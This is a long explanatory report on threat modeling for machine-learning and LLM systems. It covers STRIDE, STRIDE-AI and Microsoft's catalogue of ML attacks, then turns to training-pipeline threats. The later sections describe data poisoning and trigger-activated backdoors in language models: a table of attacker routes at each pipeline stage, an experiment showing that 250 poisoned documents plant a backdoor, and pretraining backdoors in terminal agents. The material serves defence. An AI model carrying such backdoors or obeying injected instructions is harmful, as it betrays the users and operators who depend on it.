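# Threat Modeling Methods for Machine Learning and LLM Applications

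## Threat modeling and the parts of an AI system

Threat modeling is a software security practice in which a system's builders draw a diagram of it, ask how an attacker could abuse each part, and decide what to do about each threat, ideally before release. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement of principles by a group of practitioners, defines it as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics." The written result, called a threat model, describes the system, the threats to it, and the planned response to each. It is different from a machine-learning model, which is a trained program that turns an input into a prediction or a piece of text. An asset is anything the team wants to protect, such as customer records, passwords or the correctness of a payment.

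Engineers developed threat modeling for ordinary software, mostly at Microsoft between 1999 and the late 2000s. Teams now apply it to systems that contain machine-learning models, which have parts and weaknesses its inventors did not have in mind.

### Four questions

Much current practice hangs on four questions that Adam Shostack, who ran threat modeling for Microsoft's development process and now trains companies in it, refined between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives them as follows:

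1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

A team usually answers "What are we working on?" with a drawing, such as a whiteboard sketch, a formal diagram or a chart of messages between programs. Shostack chose "working on" because it keeps attention on the part that people are already changing. "What are we building?" would invite the team to re-examine everything that already exists, where changes take a lot of work.

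Specialised tools such as STRIDE and attack trees help answer "What can go wrong?", though Shostack wants people who know neither to be able to answer it. For "What are we going to do about it?", a team has the usual risk management options of mitigating a threat, eliminating it, transferring it to someone else or accepting it. Shostack's example of elimination is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. The company never uses the pictures again, so it may be better to stop collecting them than to secure them.

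The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed, that the team had found some threats and that someone had filed the bugs. It now also covers whether the exercise was worth the effort and whether the team would do it again. It is the hardest of the four questions to answer with evidence. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article that set out Microsoft's method for outside developers, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues conceded that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

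### Drawing the system

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram (DFD), a notation that predates threat modeling. It has four elements, which Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, defines roughly like this:

- An external entity is anything outside the team's control: a person, a web site, another company's system. Its symbol is a rectangle.
- A process is code that runs. Its symbol is a circle.
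- A data store is data at rest, such as a file or a database. Its symbol is a pair of parallel lines.
- A data flow is the movement of information between the other elements. Its symbol is an arrow.

Security engineers added a fifth mark, the trust boundary, which is a dotted line between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. Shostack describes the two sides as running at different privilege levels, such as a public web page and the database behind it. Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries "perhaps the most subjective" part of the notation, and two competent people may well draw them in different places.

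In one worked example of a data flow diagram, a company wants to collect accounting files from its sales staff, analyse them on a server and produce weekly reports. The obvious diagram puts the staff's laptops on one side of a trust boundary and the server on the other, with a database at the end that nobody reads. This is a mistake in the diagram, which should also show who uses the stored data. The improved version adds that reader and treats everything on the laptops as external entities. An attacker who controls a laptop can bypass the company's software and send the server anything, so the server's designers should assume nothing about what happens on the laptops.

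Real diagrams are larger than this one. Shostack puts the typical range at 10 to 150 elements.

### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of six classes of threat, named for their initials, that helps answer the question "What can go wrong?" It dates from April 1, 1999, when *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) urged all of Microsoft's product teams to use it at the design stage. Some sources wrongly give later dates, partly because the paper appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public view for over a decade, and partly because writers associate STRIDE with the company's better-known security drive. A textbook chapter, *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), places it within the Trustworthy Computing initiative, which Bill Gates announced only in January 2002, even though the person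 who put the acronym together for the original paper co-wrote the book.

Kohnfelder and Garg also distinguished threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, which people often confuse. A threat is something undesirable that could happen to the system, whether or not anyone intends it. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. For example, sending passwords over the network unencrypted is a vulnerability. The threat is that a stranger could log in as a customer, and the attack is listening to the traffic for a password and using it to log in.

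Each STRIDE class is the failure of one property that a secure system should have. The pairings and most of the examples in the table below follow *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), a teaching aid for Microsoft's developers.

| Class | Property violated | Example in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication (knowing who someone is) | An attacker's server poses as microsoft.com |
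| Tampering | Integrity (only proper changes to data and code) | Someone alters a packet as it crosses the network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (no one can plausibly deny an action) | A user changes a file, then denies it, and no log exists |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A company's customer list ends up on a public web site |
| Denial of service | Availability | One cheap packet ties up seconds of processor time |
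| Elevation of privilege | Authorization (people do only what they may) | A remote internet user runs commands on the server |

The STRIDE classes overlap. An attacker who impersonates an administrator commits spoofing and also gains the administrator's powers, which is elevation of privilege. Hernan and colleagues advise against agonising over which label to use. Gaps are more serious. A badly configured medical device may injure a patient, and the textbook chapter notes that no STRIDE class covers physical harm. It suggests, half seriously, adding a final D for "damage" or "danger".

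### Which classes to check for which element

Microsoft's teams at first looked for threats by brainstorming, which worked unevenly and was hard for people with little security training. STRIDE-per-element replaced brainstorming with a rule that the analyst checks each element in the diagram only for the threat classes that tend to affect that type of element.

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
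|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | yes | | yes | | | |
| Process | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data store | | yes | if it is a log | yes | yes | |
| Data flow | | yes | | yes | yes | |

Logs get the extra check because they are the evidence that defeats a denial, so an attacker has a motive to delete them.

The rule generates long lists quickly. Take a diagram with one user, one process and one data store, with a data flow in each direction between neighbours. The user requires 2 checks, the process 6, the store 3 and the four flows 12, for a total of 23. Many of the threats on such a list turn out to be harmless, so the analyst has to decide which ones matter. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* describes a similarly small diagram with at least 18 threats. Its example of a harmless one is the spoofing of a caller when the component serves all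 callers alike.

The rule ensures that nobody forgets a class of threat. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines*, security engineer Michael Howard describes a customer whose remote devices monitored critical infrastructure. The customer had encrypted the connection, which dealt with tampering and information disclosure on the data flow. But a device runs code, so it counts as a process, and the S (spoofing) in its row raised the question of whether someone could impersonate it. The system never authenticated its devices, so an attacker could have swapped in a fake one that reported normal conditions while the infrastructure came under attack.

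Every adaptation of the rule to AI inherits its basis in past vulnerabilities. According to Shostack's 2008 paper, the rule derives from an unpublished analysis by Shawn Hernan and Howard of known vulnerabilities from the public CVE catalogue and Microsoft's response centre. It therefore summarises which flaws Microsoft had been fixing in its products. Shostack makes "no claim of universal applicability" for it and expects other organisations to extend or replace it. An empty cell means that a threat was rare in that record, but it may be common in a different kind of system.

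Hernan and colleagues caution that working part by part can miss threats, because new ones often appear when components are joined. Components that each resist spoofing, for example, may still be vulnerable to it in combination.

An attack tree takes the attacker's point of view, starting from a single goal, such as reading a customer's mail, and breaking it into steps. Some steps are alternatives (OR), such as guessing the password or tricking the customer into revealing it. Others are all required (AND), such as stealing the encrypted password file and cracking it. Analysts can then attach costs or likelihoods to the steps and work out which route an attacker would prefer.

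### What an AI system is made of

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a standard reference for the machine-learning side. It distinguishes predictive systems, which for example label an image or flag a transaction as fraud, from generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. Both learn from examples, called training data. Training adjusts a model's weights, a large set of numbers, until the model's errors on those examples are small. Anyone who can copy the weights and run them has the model. Running the trained model on a new input is called inference.

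Large language models (LLMs) are trained in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large amount of text, much of it from the public internet. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of good answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. Different organisations often handle these stages. One company may pre-train a model, a second may fine-tune it, and a third may build a product on it without access to the data the first one used.

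At inference, an LLM reads a single sequence of tokens, its context window. The application's code builds this sequence from several sources, a step called prompt assembly. The sequence usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by what the user typed. Many applications add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and places them in the context window. With RAG, a company's customer-support assistant can answer from the current returns policy without anyone retraining the model.

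Some applications let the model take actions as well as produce text. A tool call is model output that other software executes, such as a request to query a database, send an email or issue a refund. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses a tool call, the software executes it and adds the result to the context window, and the model chooses again until the task is done or something stops it. Each turn can add text from a new source, and an outsider may control some of these sources.

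In theory, these parts fit DFD notation well enough. Training data, weights and the document store are data stores, while training, inference, prompt assembly and the tools are processes.

### The basic attacks on models

Five kinds of attack recur throughout the literature, and the definitions here mostly follow Vassilev and colleagues.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have made image classifiers label stop signs as speed-limit signs this way.

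Poisoning corrupts a model's training data or weights so that the system misbehaves later. A poisoned model may behave normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a small square of white pixels in the corner of an image. Poisoning also includes planting false or malicious documents in a retrieval store, which changes an assistant's answers without changing its weights.

Model extraction is the theft of a model, or of details of its design, by an attacker who can only query it and study its outputs. The attacker may accept a copy that performs about as well as the original, and often wants it mainly to prepare other attacks.

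Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be a serious breach if, for instance, every record belongs to a patient with the same disease.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application, and indirect when it arrives in other content the model reads, such as a web page, a retrieved document or an email.

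### Where the classical method comes under strain

Two facts about these systems make trouble for a method from the era of hand-written software.

A machine-learning model differs from an ordinary program in that its behaviour comes from data. When an attacker breaks a rule in an ordinary program, an engineer can find the line of code and correct it. A trained model's rules are spread across its weights, where no engineer wrote them and none can simply read them. An attacker who changes a data store during training can therefore change what a process does months later, in a different company, without touching any code. Defences are also weaker in kind. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the sort of security proofs that support modern cryptography, and developers adopt most protections because they appear to work in practice. An opinion article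 in Infosecurity Magazine argues that STRIDE assumed software is deterministic, whereas the defender of a generative system can offer only statistical assurance. An attack listed as "mitigated" in a threat model for such a system may still succeed one time in fifty.

A language model also receives instructions and data in the same form, as tokens in one sequence. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Because of how the context window works, language models have no equivalent separation.

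Suppose an assistant reads a customer's email before answering it. In a DFD the email is a data flow, and the rule prescribes checks for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A hostile email can pass all three because it arrives on time, unread by outsiders and unaltered. The nearest class is elevation of privilege, under which Kohnfelder and Garg had already listed running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process. That check applies to the process that receives the email, and it helps only an analyst who already knows that plain English can work as a command.

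## STRIDE applied to models, training data and inference

Security researchers began adapting STRIDE to machine learning before LLM applications were common, so the early methods deal mostly with predictive systems. Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* (2021) presents one such method, mainly for data. Their longer version, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), adds models and design documents. Despite its name, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's *STRIDE-AI* (2026) presents a separate framework, for generative AI.

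Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI keeps the six threat classes but changes how the analyst selects them. In STRIDE-per-element, the type of element determines which classes to check. In STRIDE-AI, the analyst picks an asset, identifies how it could fail, decides which security property each failure would violate, and selects the STRIDE class that corresponds to that property.

### Life cycle and assets

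The analysis starts from the life cycle of a machine-learning system. Once a team has settled its requirements, the work goes through five stages:

- Data management: the team collects raw data and cleans it.
- Model learning: the team chooses a type of model and trains it on labelled examples.
- Model tuning: the team adjusts the hyper-parameters, which are settings that control how training runs, and checks the model against separate validation data.
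- Model deployment: the model makes predictions from real inputs.
- Model maintenance: the team monitors the model and retrains it when conditions change.

Each stage uses and produces assets, which fall into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, tools (such as training libraries) and artefacts (such as architecture documents and hardware designs). *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had already used almost the same categories and the five-step process that STRIDE-AI follows. STRIDE-AI mainly adds security properties redefined for machine learning and a mapping from assets to STRIDE classes.

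Mauri and Damiani work out this mapping only for data, models and artefacts, so an analyst who wants to cover actors, processes and tools has to extend it. Actors matter because people with legitimate access can do a lot of damage to a training pipeline. ENISA's list of threat actors, for example, includes insiders who sabotage a company's dataset.

### How each asset could fail

To find threats, STRIDE-AI borrows failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a technique that began in the military and spread to aerospace and manufacturing. A failure mode is a way in which an asset can fail, and an effect is the harm that follows. The analysis has four steps:

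1. The owner of each asset lists its functions, including what it must not do.
2. The people managing the work note which functions depend on other assets, which links the assets into a network.
3. They identify defects that could impair a function, with their causes and effects. These defects are the failure modes.
4. A security analyst maps the failure modes to threats.

Validation data provides an independent check on a model during training. Teams often stop training when validation error rises too far, since this suggests that the model has started to fit the quirks of its training examples. An attacker who alters even one validation record may be able to artificially raise the error, which ends training early and leaves a weaker model.

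FMEA also finds failures that need no attacker. If a team cleans and transforms its whole dataset before setting some of it aside for testing, information about the test data can leak into training and make the model look more accurate than it is. STRIDE was not designed for accidental errors like this, and the two methods sometimes fit together poorly. For example, the mapping classifies vague requirements as a denial-of-service threat, although Mauri and Damiani know of no direct attack on requirements.

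### The redefined security properties

Mauri and Damiani keep STRIDE's usual pairing of classes with security properties but redefine the properties for a model:

- Authenticity (spoofing): the model verifiably generated the output that people attribute to it.
- Integrity (tampering): unauthorized third parties cannot change or add to the information that the life cycle uses or generates.
- Non-repudiation (repudiation): nobody can deny that the model generated its output.
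- Confidentiality (information disclosure): running the model exposes nothing except its input and output.
- Availability (denial of service): the model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise.
- Authorization (elevation of privilege): only authorized parties can give the model inputs and receive its outputs.

Of the security properties that STRIDE covers, the meaning of availability changes the most for machine learning. A prediction service that answers every request on time still counts as unavailable if its answers are useless, so poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy is a kind of denial of service.

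The following table shows how some of the assets go from failure mode to property to STRIDE class.

| Asset | Example of a failure mode | Properties at stake | STRIDE classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Enough records are missing, spurious or mislabelled to shift the model's decisions | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering |
| Validation data | An altered record ends training early | Integrity, availability | Tampering, denial of service |
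| Model parameters (such as weights) | The weights carry hidden information into the outputs | Confidentiality, availability, authorization | Information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
| Trained model | Real inputs differ so much from the training data that performance drops | Integrity, availability | Tampering, denial of service |
| Deployed model | Someone doctors the model to benefit an outsider | All six | All six |
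| Model architecture | The design reveals details that help an attacker | Authenticity, confidentiality | Spoofing, information disclosure |

The result depends heavily on which row the analyst chooses. A file of neural-network weights is arguably both "model parameters" and "a trained model". As model parameters it gets no tampering check, and as a trained model it gets no information disclosure check, although an attacker could replace or copy the file. Under the classical rule, the file would count as a data store and get both checks. It seems safer to use the STRIDE-AI mapping alongside STRIDE-per-element than in place of it.

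Adversarial examples are also hard to place. Suppose an authorized customer submits a subtly altered image and receives the wrong label. The customer has changed only their own input, the model generated the output, and no secret has leaked. Availability is the closest fit because the output is not useful, but a confident wrong label hardly looks like random noise. Mauri and Damiani put versions of this attack in the rows for raw data, learning algorithms and deployed models. Each row has a different set of classes, so their mapping does not settle which class applies.

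### When is training data confidential?

Mauri and Damiani give a formal definition for only one of the properties, the confidentiality of a training set. Let f be a labelled training set and F the model that results from training on it. Pick any entry e in f, replace it with a random entry r, and train again. This gives a second model, F′, whose training set is

f − {e} + {r}

The training set f is confidential if, for any entry e, someone who observes F running can infer no more about e than someone who observes F′.

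The replacement separates what a model reveals about the world from what it reveals about one record. Suppose e is a hospital patient's record and the model F has learned that smokers are more likely to develop lung disease. An observer who knows that the patient smokes can infer that they have a higher risk of lung disease, but could infer the same from F′, which was not trained on the record, so this is not a breach. Learning something from F that only the patient's own record could have supplied would be a breach.

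A nearest-neighbour classifier fails this test. It labels a new point x by copying the label of the closest training point, p(x), so F(x) = f(p(x)). Anyone who queries the model with the patient's exact details gets the label in the patient's record. After the replacement, the same query returns someone else's label. The training set is part of the model, so deploying the model discloses it.

The definition draws on differential privacy, a mathematical standard from Cynthia Dwork, but is stricter. Differential privacy lets a single entry change the probability of any result by a limited factor, and the designer sets the limit. Mauri and Damiani ask for "the same information", with no allowance. In 2021 they called this "an achievable goal", which seems optimistic, since a model that learns from its examples will usually retain some trace of them. They also provide no way to measure how far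 a real model falls short. The definition helps explain what a team should protect, but the team could not use it as a pass mark.

The definition also has little effect on the rest of the method. It covers training, validation and augmented data (training data expanded with altered or synthetic examples), yet none of the rows for these assets includes confidentiality. An analyst who follows the mapping will therefore not consider membership inference until they reach the deployed model.

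### A solar plant, worked through

Mauri and Damiani test the method on a real system. Lightsource, a European renewable energy company, wanted to predict hardware failures at its solar power stations so it could repair components before they broke. The prediction model ran on TOREADOR, a data platform from an EU research project.

Sensors at each station send readings such as voltage, current and power to a data logger, a card with a hardware root of trust that signs the readings. The card forwards them to Lightsource's platform, where a software agent pre-processes the data and strips metadata from everything except training data. Lightsource then streams the data to TOREADOR, which uses it to train the model or make predictions. The predictions go back to Lightsource, where staff view them on a dashboard and decide what to service.

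The analyst first looks up the threats to each asset. The training data stream counts as labelled data, which needs authenticity and integrity, so its threats are spoofing and tampering. The trained model needs integrity and availability, so its threats are tampering and denial of service. The analyst then works with the system's developers to find out how each threat could come about, and draws the results as threat trees (attack trees for a single threat).

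Spoofing here means that an attacker poses as Lightsource's platform to TOREADOR, or as TOREADOR to Lightsource. Either the connection between the platforms has no authentication or the attacker has stolen credentials. The threat would be much the same in any system that spans two organisations.

Tampering is more specific to machine learning. Khalifa University's *STRIDE AI* lecture slides include a tree of tampering attacks. An attacker can inject new records with random labels, or modify existing records by changing the readings or flipping the labels. For example, an attacker might label readings from before a breakdown as normal. With enough of these flipped labels, the model would learn to ignore the warning signs.

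The data logger's signature rules out some of these options. An attacker without the card's key cannot sign an invented reading, so a receiver that checks signatures will reject it. This is why Mauri and Damiani delete the injection branch from the tree. The label-flipping branch stays because Lightsource's platform adds the labels after the card has signed the readings, so an attacker can flip a label without invalidating the signature.

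The platform could sign each record again after labelling it. This would protect the label on its way to TOREADOR, but not against someone who can already change labels on Lightsource's platform. It also wouldn't protect against a stolen signing key, and the lecture slides include an attacker who gets physical access to the root of trust at a sensor site.

For the trained model, Mauri and Damiani describe an attacker with remote access to the platform who switches the model from fast graphics processors to ordinary ones. This doubles the delay, and predictions arrive too late to be useful. They classify the attack as tampering, though its effect is a denial of service. This threat and both threats to the training data rate as medium risk on DREAD, a scheme for rating threats.

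In the 2022 version, the case study's full mapping assigns spoofing and tampering to all eight data assets but information disclosure to none. Yet Lightsource runs an agent whose job includes removing metadata, and the plants' metadata include their locations and details of their owners. The mapping therefore omits the threat that this privacy control addresses. The classical rule would have prevented this omission, because it prescribes an information disclosure check for every data flow. The lecture slides do cover one such threat, eavesdropping on the connection between the sensors and the system that collects their data, with encryption as the countermeasure.

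The case study shows that a knowledgeable analyst can use STRIDE-AI to reach a specific, non-obvious finding about labels. It is weaker evidence that others would reach it, because the method's designers did the analysis themselves and did not compare the method with ordinary STRIDE. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight methods in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* and found no supporting tool for either version of STRIDE-AI, and no evaluation beyond a case study. They left STRIDE-AI out of their own trial, which focused on methods for generative AI.

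### Microsoft's list of attacks

Microsoft had taken a different approach two years before STRIDE-AI. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) supplements the company's existing threat modeling practice with security review questions and a catalogue of eleven attacks. These include altered inputs, data poisoning, membership inference, model stealing, malicious training providers and ordinary software flaws in machine-learning libraries. Most entries have a description, countermeasures and a severity rating, and all have a "traditional parallel" that relates the attack to something security engineers already know.

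Marshall and colleagues start by assuming that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and its supplier. They regard data poisoning as the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there were no standard ways to detect it and many teams train on unvetted public data. They therefore ask teams how they would know if their data had been poisoned, and whether they could isolate the bad records and retrain, or roll back to an earlier model.

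The two methods classify the same attacks quite differently.

| Attack | Closest traditional attack, according to Marshall and colleagues | Asset and classes, according to Mauri and Damiani |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input that gets the label the attacker wants | Remote elevation of privilege | Deployed model: all six (raw data and learning algorithms also list versions of it, with fewer classes) |
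| Training data poisoned to cause particular errors | A trojaned computer on the network | Labelled data: spoofing, tampering |
| Membership inference | None: a privacy issue, not a security issue | Deployed model: all six |
| Model extraction | Information disclosure, with some doubt | Model parameters: information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
| Poisoned model from an outside party | Compromised software update, among others | Trained model: tampering, denial of service |

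Marshall and colleagues classify a targeted wrong label as elevation of privilege because the attacker is "in control of your model", and they rate it critical. They classify an attack that causes only random errors as a temporary denial of service and rate it one level lower. This distinction helps a team set priorities more than a row containing all six STRIDE classes does. Other parallels are less convincing. For model extraction, they suggest both "read-only tampering" and information disclosure, and end the entry with a question mark.

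The catalogue has a clear advantage because it includes countermeasures. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that identifying threats is of little use without guidance on security controls, and that no control framework for machine learning existed when they wrote. In the solar plant, signatures cannot detect a flipped label, but some of the poisoning defences in the Microsoft guidance might. These include monitoring the training data daily for shifts and rejecting training examples that make the model perform worse.

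A catalogue, on the other hand, does not describe the particular system. Marshall and colleagues would lead Lightsource's engineers to the threat of poisoned data, and their advice to track where data comes from would help. But the finding about labels depends on the order of signing and labelling, which an engineer is most likely to notice by drawing the system.

### Shostack's review

The lack of drawings is one of Adam Shostack's main criticisms. Two months after the guidance and its companion documents were published, he reviewed them in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) and illustrated the problem with an example from one companion, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*. In that example, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reports an abnormal scan, supposedly without needing special privileges. Shostack sketched how such a system would probably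 work. The attacker might easily get an image, but would need write access to the hospital's image store to put the altered version back. This is ordinary tampering, which ordinary access control would help to prevent.

Shostack was also puzzled by the advice to change how one views trust boundaries. He reads this as finding out where the training data comes from and marking the trust boundaries there, which a complete diagram should show anyway. A question like "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" could become an instruction to include the training data in the data-flow diagram.

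He also found very little about bias, such as facial recognition that works better for some racial groups than others. But three of the eight questions about harm to customers dealt with trolling or bad publicity, an emphasis he attributed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated into posting offensive messages. He worried that a long list of review questions would encourage teams to leave threat modeling until just before launch. He suggested asking questions in the future tense, such as "How will you know if your data is poisoned?", which a team can still address in its design.

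Shostack would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover altered-input attacks unless the analysts had special training. He left open whether the new attacks belong inside STRIDE or need a separate scheme, although he was trying out the first option in his own courses. STRIDE-AI is one attempt to fit them inside STRIDE, and it still requires analysts to know about the attacks. An analyst who has never heard of label flipping could list "tampering" for the training data and stop there.

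### Before LLM applications

Both methods have gaps because they predate the spread of LLM applications. The STRIDE-AI mapping has no row for system prompts, retrieved documents or tool calls. Its life cycle also assumes that one team can examine the whole path from raw data to deployment, but a company that builds on someone else's language model may see only the final stages.

Some of the definitions would need revision too. Authorization requires that only authorized parties can give the model inputs, but a customer-support assistant that reads incoming email is meant to accept input from anyone who knows its address. The definition does not distinguish a customer's right to ask a question from a right to give the assistant orders.

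The closest entry in Microsoft's catalogue is "neural net reprogramming", in which a crafted query makes a model perform a task its creators never intended. Marshall and colleagues treat this as abuse by a caller, and recommend strong authentication and the removal of offending accounts. Those measures could work against a user who types hostile instructions into the assistant, but they offer little protection when the instructions arrive in an email from a stranger, who may not have an account to remove.

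## Threats along the training pipeline and in data sourcing

A diagram of a large language model's training has many more trust boundaries than the diagram for the solar plant's model, which learned from readings that one company collected at its own sites. The language model learns from text that millions of strangers wrote, and several organisations may handle the model before it reaches a product.

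### The pipeline as a diagram

In the list below, "builder" means the company that pretrains the model. The stages are typical of current language models, but not every model goes through all of them.

1. Collection: a crawler copies public web pages into a store of raw text, and licensors deliver books, news archives or code. Website authors and licensors are external entities, so both flows cross a trust boundary.
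2. Filtering and labelling: software removes duplicates and spam, and people label samples of text by quality or topic. If the labellers work for a contractor, their labels cross a boundary too.
3. Pretraining: a process reads the filtered text and writes the model's weights to a data store.
4. Post-training: the builder tunes the weights on example answers, human preferences and synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. Contractors and other companies' models are external entities.
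5. Evaluation: a process runs the model on test sets, many of them public benchmarks that outsiders wrote.
6. Packaging: the builder puts the weights, settings and loading code into release files.
7. Distribution: the files go to a public model hub, a website where anyone can upload and download models. Here the weights cross a boundary, and the downloader depends on both the hub and the builder.
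8. Customer fine-tuning: another company trains the downloaded model further on its own records, such as old support conversations. Its customers wrote half of each conversation.
9. Retraining on feedback: users' ratings and conversations flow back into the post-training data.

Pretraining needs attention in a threat model because the builder's data store is full of text written by strangers, and filtering does not change its source. This is easy to miss on a quick look at the diagram, since pretraining reads only from the builder's own store.

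Attackers often try to plant a backdoor, a poisoned behaviour that only a trigger activates. The table shows what an attacker would need at each stage and which control counters the threat.

| Stage | What the attacker must control | What the attacker gains | Main controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web pages that the crawler will visit | A backdoor in any model that learns from the text | Provenance records (the source and date of each document), dataset hashes | A known source can still be hostile |
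| Filtering and labelling | A labeller's account, or knowledge of the filter's rules | Wrong labels, or poison that passes the filter | Access control on labelling, several labellers per item | Labellers can collude |
| Pretraining | The training machines, code or settings | Weights of the attacker's choosing | Access control, locked and logged settings | Insiders have legitimate access |
| Post-training | A contractor, or the model that writes synthetic data | A model that stops refusing harmful requests when it sees a trigger | Provenance records, checks on samples | A check of 1% of the records will probably miss a few dozen bad ones |
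| Evaluation | The test data, or how the team splits it from the training data | A good score for a bad model | Private held-out tests | The tests will not contain an unknown trigger |
| Packaging and distribution | A publisher's hub account, or a similar-looking name | Altered weights, or code that runs on downloaders' machines | Signed weights, safe file formats | The builder may sign a model that is already poisoned |
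| Customer fine-tuning | The base model, or some of the customer's records | A backdoor in one company's product | A hash check on the base model, access control on the records | Clean fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor |
| Retraining on feedback | Enough user accounts | Gradual drift in the direction the attacker wants | Limits per account, held-out tests before each release | Each change may be too small to notice |

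### Hashes, signatures and file formats

Some web datasets are only lists of links, and each user downloads the pages separately. After the compiler has reviewed the pages, an attacker can buy a lapsed domain and replace its page before a user downloads it. If the compiler published a hash of each page, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the page does, the user can detect the replacement. Hash checks don't catch pages that were already hostile when the compiler reviewed them, and they also reject pages that changed for innocent reasons.

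A signature lets a downloader check that a file came from the holder of a particular key. It protects release files from a dishonest hub, or from an attacker who has stolen the builder's hub password but not the signing key. It doesn't protect earlier steps, because the builder signs at the end, when an attacker may already have poisoned the data.

Safe file formats protect against an ordinary software threat, malicious code hidden in model files. Many machine-learning tools have stored weights in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. Formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and a description of their layout. Accepting only these formats prevents this attack, though the weights themselves may still encode a backdoor.

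All these controls protect data and weights from changes in transit or storage. Provenance records also let a builder exclude sources it distrusts, or find and remove one source's documents after an attack. For data from the open web, the remaining defence is to filter out poisoned text, so it matters how much of it an attacker needs.

### How much poison is enough?

Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a percentage of the dataset. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens by timing edits to land just before the snapshots that dataset builders download. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that controlling 0.1% of the pretraining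 data was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor.

Larger models look safer if an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

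Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

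The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest set would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

This is probably because a larger training set dilutes the poison but a larger model learns from fewer examples, so the two effects cancel out. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made the attack less efficient, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

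The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, was tuned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. A customer that fine-tunes on its own records therefore can't expect a large number of clean records to cancel out a few poisoned ones.

These experiments did not test much of what would make an attack dangerous. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The largest model was small by current standards, and none of the pretrained models went through realistic post-training. When Souly and colleagues kept training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning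 more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed two of these open points, a harmful behaviour and full post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that types commands into a terminal. This data included example answers, preference pairs and practice on terminal tasks.

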